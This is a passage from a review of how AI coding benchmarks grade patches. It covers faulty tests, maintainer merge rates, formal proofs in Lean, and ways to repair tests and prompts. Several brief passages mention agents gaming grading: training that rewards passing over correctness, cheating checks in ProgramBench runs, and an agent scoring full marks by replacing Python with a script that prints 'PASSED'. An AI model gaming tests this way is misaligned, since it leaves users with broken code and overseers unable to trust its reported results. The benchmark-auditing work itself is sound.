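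They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. Every category is a kind of error, so the results don't show what share of rejected patches were valid alternatives. Wu and colleagues note that the count of 53 tasks doesn't show that share either, because it measures bad tests rather than good patches.

The main example in *SWE-ABS* is debatable. It comes from a Django issue about changing how the framework passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, and the original test uses a password that is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and failed a new test whose password isn't text. But in Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue doesn't mention such passwords, and a competent programmer might reasonably assume that a password is text.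 By Aggarwal and Hu's standard, the new test may be over-specified. The 20% probably includes some acceptable patches, although the new tests will also have missed some wrong ones.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026), which checks whether generated tests can separate correct patches from incorrect ones on 619 tasks, suggests that avoiding both errors is hard. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference solution in 59.3% of tasks. The tests also judged every other sampled patch correctly in only 9.2% of tasks. This standard is demanding because one misjudged patch fails the whole task. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" come from the benchmarks' own tests.

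### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Most tests check what a program does, not whether its code is easy to read or follows the project's conventions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks and decide whether they would merge each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches came from people.

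The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

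Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and stronger tests could have caught those. Others worked but were badly written, for example too long or not in the project's style. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

The models may still be able to write acceptable patches, since each had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better. Maintainers' decisions are also partly a matter of judgement, as the 68% shows. In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, five developers judged the correctness of each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only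 118.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of the 27 tasks involved. This seems hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's finding that 23% of Verified's tasks have over-specified tests. But 27 tasks is a small sample, and a patch that fails an over-specified test can also have real faults.

#### Does untidy code cause trouble later?

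*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counted 2,717 unneeded pieces of code in 6,724 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. Tests can't detect an unneeded edit unless it changes something they check. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which an agent deleted part of a compiler's interface that the written requirements called for. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere in the program happened to catch the resulting error.

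Higher test scores don't necessarily mean better code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with the later Claude Opus 4.6 on 71 tasks that both had solved, and two DeepSeek models on 56. The later models solved more tasks overall, but their patches were not consistently better in automated code-quality checks, running time or memory use. Most patches didn't change the number of warnings from one of the two checking tools, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

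But imperfect code may matter less than it seems, at least for agents that build on it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents 100 sequences of three related changes. Each agent attempted the later changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier work. Starting from its own work lowered its success rate by 5.6 percentage points on average.

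Most of that loss came from code that already failed tests from earlier steps. When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the agent's success rate was 2.7 points higher than with the developers' code, a difference small enough to be chance. This is fairly good evidence that code that passes the tests has most of what an agent needs from existing code. But it covers only short sequences of small changes, and Pan and colleagues didn't measure how hard the code was for people to maintain.

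### The case for proofs

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that better tests can reduce the problem of wrong code but never eliminate it. They want some benchmark tasks to require a proof that the code satisfies a formal specification, which states mathematically what the code must do for every input. A program such as Lean can check the proof automatically. Their argument has five premises:

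1. **Repairs haven't been enough.** Researchers have repeatedly strengthened benchmarks such as HumanEval and SWE-bench, and each round has found wrong code that the previous tests accepted.
2. **Samples miss rare bugs.** If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it passes k randomly chosen tests is (1 − ε)^k. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 tests.
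3. **Training rewards passing.** If developers train models to pass tests, the models may learn to write code that passes rather than code that is correct.
4. **No finite suite can cover infinitely many inputs.** A wrong program can always match the tested inputs, as Meyer's formula matched the first six squares. Some properties are also impossible to decide by any general method, such as whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.
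5. **A proof can cover every input.** It also avoids the need for a general method, because the model has to prove something only about its own program.

The fourth and fifth premises are mathematically sound. The second is correct for random inputs, but testers usually choose their inputs. A good tester would try an order of exactly $50 early on, because mistakes are common at boundaries. In support of the third, Amrollahi and colleagues say that every correct program passes the tests, but an over-specified test rejects some correct programs.

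The same researchers also ran an experiment with two sets of small programming tasks in Lean. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs, 382 of which passed the tests. Each model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each of its programs correct and, if that failed, 50 more to prove it wrong. The models proved 66 correct and none wrong, which left 316 without a verdict. The experiment therefore found no wrong program that had passed the tests, and the researchers accept that most of the 316 are probably correct. It measured how hard it was for these models to write proofs, and newer models would surely prove more.

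#### Six bugs in Lean

To show that the approach can apply to real software, the researchers wrote specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench projects, chosen from about 20 attempts.

| Project | The bug | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | A search for derangements (rearrangements in which every item moves) compares each candidate with the sorted list, not the original | Every accepted candidate differs from the original list at every position |
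| SymPy | A classifier treats x⁴ + y² = c as a sum of fourth powers | All exponents in an accepted equation are equal |
| scikit-learn | Code that reuses earlier regression weights copies them into two rows with the same sign | The two rows have opposite signs |
| scikit-learn | A model with one input feature returns a single number, not a list | The result is always a list |
| Astropy | A file with the wrong extension counts as an astronomical image if another argument looks like one | When the input is a file path, only the extension matters |
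| Astropy | Combining data that has a mask with data that has none causes a crash | The operation always returns a result |

In each case, they proved that the fixed code satisfies the specification and that the old code violates it. The specifications are short, with a median of 28 lines.

Amrollahi and colleagues emphasise that the projects' tests had accepted the old code, but each task's fail-to-pass tests reject it, so the benchmark already detects these bugs. The specifications are useful because they're general. For example, a patch that handled only the lists in SymPy's tests would pass those tests but violate the specification for derangements. But the proofs apply to simplified Lean versions of the Python code, so an error in the translation could make a valid proof irrelevant to the real program.

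#### Specifications can be wrong too

A proof guarantees only what the specification requires. A program that rejects every candidate would satisfy the specification for derangements, which restricts only the candidates that the program accepts. The researchers left this gap deliberately so that each specification would target one bug. A list of completely wrong numbers would satisfy the specification for the scikit-learn model. A benchmark that used either specification as its only requirement would accept wrong code, just as a weak test does.

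A formal specification can also be too strict, for example if it forbade full stops in initials when the request didn't mention them.

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a formal specification is easier to review than a test suite because it states the general rule, which a reader of the tests would have to infer from examples. They propose that human experts check each specification once, when they build the benchmark. The argument is convincing for a function that sorts a list, but a specification would be much harder to check for a feature with hundreds of lines of code and dozens of small design choices. Someone would also still have to judge whether the formal rule matches an informal request.

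Language models have also struggled to write such rules. In *CODESPECBENCH*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked them to write Python conditions that code for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified must satisfy. A set of conditions counted as adequate if, when the project's tests ran, it accepted the fixed program's behaviour and rejected the buggy program's. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on 20.2% of tasks. Many failures came from trouble with references to other parts of the project, not from misunderstanding the issue, and newer models would probably do better. Even the successful conditions may have gaps, because the researchers checked them only on the inputs in the tests.

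## How can a benchmark's tests be made to match what the task asks?

When a task and its tests disagree, a benchmark builder can change the tests, change the prompt, or design tasks in which the two are less likely to disagree. Changing the tests involves a trade-off. Let S again be the set of programs that do what the prompt asks, and T the set that pass the tests. Loosening a test expands T to a larger set T′, and then

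$$S \setminus T' \subseteq S \setminus T \quad\text{and}\quad T' \setminus S \supseteq T \setminus S$$

Loosening a benchmark's tests can reduce the number of correct programs they reject, but it can also increase the number of incorrect programs they accept. Tightening the tests has the opposite effects. To reduce both errors, a builder has to loosen the tests in some places and tighten them in others.

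In the initials task, a builder could loosen the test by ignoring full stops and tighten it by adding a second name, Grace Hopper.

| Output for Ada Lovelace | Correct? | Original test | Full stops ignored | Full stops ignored and second name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AL" | yes | passes | passes | passes |
| "A.L." | yes | fails | passes | passes |
| "A.L" (last full stop missing) | no | fails | passes | passes |
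| "AL", whatever the name | no | passes | passes | fails |

A test that ignores full stops accepts "A.L.", but it also accepts the program that forgets the last full stop. A test that accepted only "AL" or "A.L." would reject that program, but it would also reject "A. L.", which many people would consider correct. A builder who ran either test only on the reference solution and the unfinished code would miss these errors. The builder therefore needs to check every repair against several programs already known to be right or wrong. In their experiment with loosened tests, Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that their checks could detect a test that was still too strict for known solutions, but not one that had become too loose.

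### Editing the tests

*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in less widely used programming languages, includes repairs to tests that were too strict and to tests that were too lenient. In one task, a description could arrive in either of two text formats, binary or charlist. The original tests required the program to convert charlists to binaries, which wasn't in the prompt, and rejected three patches by a Claude Opus model. The repaired tests still require the program to preserve a binary description exactly, and the three patches pass. In another task, the original tests checked five types of error but missed others that the prompt explicitly covered, so a wrong patch passed. The repaired tests check the missing types and reject that patch.

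SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Zheng, Shang and colleagues released in 2026, applies such repairs to SWE-Bench Pro. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its builders collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102. They revised 75 of these because the tests were too narrow, requiring particular strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task didn't specify. They then checked the revised tasks by running models on them.

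Starting from public reports saves work but finds only problems that somebody has reported. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 201 of the 656 public tasks outside those 75, so many strict tests probably remain. Trial runs by models are also a weak check on a repair, because a model that remembers the original code can pass even if the prompt is still incomplete.

The builders also blocked websites that host code and hid leftover test files. Dan and colleagues report that, with these leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. The repairs affected only 102 tasks, so they could not have changed as many results as closing the leaks did.

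### Adding details to the prompt

Dan and colleagues did the opposite in their own revision of SWE-Bench Pro, editing the prompts and leaving the hidden tests almost untouched. Under their rule, the prompt must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the solution achieves it.

One of Dan and colleagues' tasks is to add a way to list installed Mac applications to vuls, a security scanner. When the program can't read an application's name, the hidden test expects "Sample". The original prompt didn't mention removing the ending ".app", so models reported "Sample.app" and failed. Once the prompt included this requirement, all five systems they compared solved the task, which no system had solved before. Most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements were short additions like this one, giving an exact value, string, order or function signature.

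To check an edited prompt, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence than the opinion of a reviewer who has seen the tests, but one engineer's success doesn't prove that every reasonable solution would pass. Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

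Editing the prompt to fit a test doesn't change which programs pass, so unlike weakening the test, it can't let new wrong programs through. This is a better reason to edit the prompt than the one Dan and colleagues give. They argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures, but adding a requirement to the prompt changes that too. Editing the prompt also can't fix a test that already lets wrong programs pass. In one task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests covered only what happens when a new cache fails, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The engineers weren't writing new tests, so they discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired only one.

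Prompts can also contain too much information. The prompt for a task from the email service Tutanota specified which block of code to change. The repaired prompt describes only which error the application should report when decryption fails. *Longtail-SWE* had a similar problem and blanked out 113 passages in 56 of its 202 tasks because they hinted at the implementation.

Even a general instruction can have side effects. SWE-Bench Pro's original prompts told agents not to modify any tests. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran its own tests in 28% of runs on that benchmark and GPT-5.4 in 18%, compared with over 80% on the DeepSWE benchmark. The tasks differ in other ways, but the instruction probably discouraged the good habit of writing and running tests. Dan and colleagues removed it and had the grading program undo any changes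 to test files instead.

### Rewriting descriptions after failures

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* had Claude Opus 4.8 write descriptions from tests, and then used models to find the bad ones. Claude was given the tests that developers had added in a code change, along with any related messages and issues, but not the developers' code. It had to name every function that the tests call and describe the behaviour they check, without asking for anything else. This keeps untested behaviour out of the description, but it also means that any behaviour the tests miss is missing from the description.

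Models then attempted 14,921 of these descriptions without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58.3% of them at least once in eight attempts each. GPT-5.6 made eight attempts at each of the rest and solved another 5.5% of the total. When both models failed, two models looked for behaviour that the tests required but the description left out. The builders had 294 faulty descriptions rewritten, and GPT-5.6 then solved 75 of them. Technical failures cut short the checks on the other 219.

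Most of the rewriting came later, when three models reviewed the descriptions alongside the tests and listed 8,539 details missing from 1,699 descriptions. Other models used these lists to rewrite the descriptions, and all three reviewers then reviewed the new versions. In the final benchmark, 22.7% of the descriptions are rewrites. Models pass tasks with rewritten descriptions at almost the same rate as tasks with unchanged ones, differing by −0.5 to +1.9 percentage points, which suggests that the rewrites are about as clear as the rest.

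In the early attempts, both models failed on one in five of the descriptions in the final benchmark. The builders kept these descriptions if the reviewers found nothing missing or a rewrite had fixed the problem. Ten models later passed these tasks only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the other tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the later models were stronger and some descriptions had changed. But it suggests that when models repeatedly fail a task, it's better to reread the description than to discard it. No human has yet checked whether the descriptions are adequate, though the builders have planned a review of 80 requests.

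### Testing only what a user can observe

Many strict tests depend on names or structures inside the code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) avoids such tests by checking only a program's visible behaviour. An agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and must write a program that behaves the same way. It can use any programming language and any code structure. The hidden tests run the new program and check what it prints, which files it creates and whether it reports success.

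The agent can run the original program any number of times. If a hidden test requires an oddly worded error message, the agent can trigger the same error and read the message. This solves a problem with R2E, where the original function's quirks could become requirements that the model had no way to discover. The agent still has to find the right command to run, but the documentation lists the available options, and an audit found no tests that used undocumented ones.

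Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests after exploring each program, its source code and any existing tests. A checking program flagged weak tests, such as those that confirmed only that a command had succeeded, and the model revised them. This reduced the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the builders then deleted the tests it could still pass. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. But a dummy program is much easier to reject than a plausible wrong one, so these figures don't show how well the tests catch subtle mistakes.

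Yang and colleagues' claim that a solution that fails is definitely incorrect holds only if the goal is to copy the original program, including its bugs. The approach suits command-line tools better than libraries, whose users call functions by name.

#### Using a published standard

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the required behaviour from published standards, such as those that define file formats and internet protocols. In each of the 22 tasks, the agent must write a complete piece of software, such as a parser for C or a decoder for ZIP files. It receives the standard, a statement of the goal and unusual cases, a fixed list of function names and types, and 10% of the tests. The rest are hidden.

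A standard has an advantage over most prompts because it was written without reference to the benchmark's tests. If a solution fails, an auditor can look up the rule and decide whether the solution or the test is wrong. The benchmark's builders took many of the tests from the standards, generated others with language models and random changes to inputs, and reviewed the results by hand.

The solutions must be in MoonBit, a new language with little public code that models could have memorised. Models may still know how to write the same parser in another language, but translating it takes work. Agents can submit repeatedly and learn whether they have passed the hidden tests, so those tests influence the final program and aren't a fully independent check. The main limitation is that most software has no published standard, and even these tasks needed a fixed list of names.

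### Writing the task and its tests together

Engineers wrote the tasks and tests in Datacurve's *DeepSWE* from scratch. According to Epoch AI, the 113 tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five languages, and nobody has added the solutions to those projects, which limits contamination. The tests should accept any solution that behaves as the prompt describes. For example, one task, quoted in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to let programmers using the ABS language take every second or third item from a list by writing `value[start:end:step]`. A test can check this by running a short ABS program, regardless of how the solution organises its code.

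The prompts average 2,158 characters, less than half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, yet the reference solutions add about five times as much code. This suggests that a prompt can be short and still fair if the tests don't check internal details.

To compare the two benchmarks, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge the patches. VentureBeat reports the results:

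| Error in the tests' verdict | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong patch | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Rejected a correct patch | 24% | 1.1% |

These seem to be shares of all the patches, since the SWE-Bench Pro figures add up to the total error rate of about 32%. The difference is large, but Datacurve was evaluating its own product with a fallible judge. Other audits found more problems. *TestJack* counted 29 of the 113 prompts as underspecified, although by its own rather broad rule. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran the reference solutions soon after the release, and four failed their own tests even when run alone. Kim couldn't tell whether the cause was the tasks, flaky tests or changes in the software around them. All 113 had failed in Kim's first run because Kim's machine was missing a component, which shows why auditors should check their set-up before blaming the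 benchmark.

The table compares the three benchmarks that avoid building tasks from old issues and their tests.

| | ProgramBench | SWE-AGI | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 22 | 113 |
| What defines correct behaviour | An existing program | A published standard and task statement | A prompt by an engineer |
| Size of a solution | Median original has 8,635 lines | 1,000 to 10,000 lines | Average reference adds 668 lines |
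| Best resolved rate at release | 0% | 86.4% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 70% (GPT-5.5) |

Newer models would probably do better on all three. ProgramBench's zero is partly due to all-or-nothing grading, since its median task has 770 tests. But most programs weren't close. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

### Should the prompt state everything?

Adding every tested detail to a prompt can make a task fair but less useful. Suppose the task is to write a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. A good programmer would stop a malicious archive from overwriting files elsewhere on the computer, even if nobody mentioned it. A hidden test for this may look over-specified if the prompt omits the requirement, but if the prompt includes it, the benchmark no longer measures whether the model would have thought of it. A benchmark whose prompts cover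 every such case mainly measures how well a model follows instructions, while Kim and colleagues found that real users rarely describe even the main behaviour they want.

The objection is valid, but only for some details. Even a skilled model can't infer that a function must be called `get_annotation` or that a date widget must return "0-0-0". If the prompt omits such details, the tests measure luck or memory. But almost any competent programmer would agree that protecting files outside the folder matters. A prompt should therefore state arbitrary choices, and may leave out precautions that a competent programmer would take anyway. If the benchmark's builder isn't sure whether a detail is arbitrary, several programmers can attempt the task without seeing the tests. If they make different reasonable choices, the prompt should state which one the tests require.

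Letting the agent ask questions would deal with some of the remaining cases. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program in ProgramBench to asking a product manager what should happen. Four of the models they studied spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running it. For an ordinary task, a builder could give the detailed requirements to a second model that answers only what the agent asks. The agent could then find out whether archives might write outside the folder, but it would get no hint of the danger unless it asked.

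Letting the agent ask a second model about the task would make a benchmark harder to run fairly. The second model might reveal too much, or answer the same question differently in different runs. An agent could also ask about everything and end up with the full specification, so the benchmark would have to limit the questions or report how many the agent used. But models would get credit for asking good questions, whereas most current benchmarks force them to guess.

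### Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a language model uses to score an answer. For code, the criteria might include whether the patch follows the project's conventions, reuses existing functions and avoids unrelated changes. Tests rarely measure these qualities. ProgramBench's tests, for example, did not reward better design. For the four models that Yang and colleagues compared, even the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had only 10% to 29% as many functions as the original programs, and most put nearly all their code in a few files.

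*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) combines unit tests with a quality rubric. Its system, SessionFarmer, turns records of real sessions between programmers and coding agents into tasks graded both ways. The sessions rarely come with usable tests, so SessionFarmer writes its own. It improves these tests by running them on deliberately altered programs, which they should reject, and on the work of a solver that hasn't seen them, which can reveal unfair requirements. The rubric can cover what the tests don't check.

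Language models are much less reliable at judging whether code is correct. *BOBA* showed ten models finished programs one at a time, half of them right and half wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The models were right only 53% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong programs. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40%, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones. Some models also favoured their own work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models'. Judges also often disagree with each other. When Yang and colleagues had nine judges look for cheating in ProgramBench runs, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the three stronger models.

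Models do better when they have specific steps to follow. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) has an agent check repairs to 200 web applications by using each one in a browser. One test checks that the bug is gone, and the other checks that existing features still work. On the bug test, the agent passed 0.2% of the broken applications and 99.8% of the repaired ones, at an average cost of $0.16. These figures support asking a model to carry out a particular check instead of giving a general opinion. They don't mean that the agent would judge every attempted repair this accurately, because telling an unfixed program from the official fix is much easier than spotting a subtle mistake.

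A rubric is most useful as a separate score for qualities that tests can't measure. If it were combined with the test results, a program that doesn't work could make up lost points by being tidy, and the score would depend on which model did the judging.

### A procedure for benchmark builders

A builder could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Match each test to a reason.** For every name, value and message that the tests require, find the sentence in the prompt or the convention in the code that settles it. If there isn't one, state the detail, loosen the test or drop the task.
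2. **Collect correct solutions.** Use the reference solution and at least one written by somebody who has seen only the prompt. Run each several times. All of them should pass every time.
3. **Collect wrong solutions.** Use the unfinished code, an empty submission and versions of the reference solution with plausible mistakes, like those in SWE-ABS. All of them should fail.
4. **Run strong agents and read their work.** Include passes as well as failures, because weak tests show up only among the passes. In Dan and colleagues' audit, reading failed runs exposed 39 faulty tasks that a comparison of the prompts and tests had missed.
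5. **Check again after every change.** Run the full collection of correct and wrong solutions whenever the prompt, the tests or the software environment changes.
6. **Grade in a clean copy.** Apply only the agent's patch to a fresh container. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could otherwise get full marks by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED".

The builder should publish enough for others to check the result. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builder did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the builder should report both scores. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard when they advertise results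 on private benchmarks.

The most useful thing to publish is a verdict on each task and the reason for it. After its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI didn't release its labels for individual tasks, so other researchers couldn't simply remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. Kim recommends publishing the results of running every reference solution; running them for DeepSWE took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. Builders should also number each revised version of a benchmark and keep the old grades available, so that readers can tell whether a score rose because the models improved or because the tests changed.
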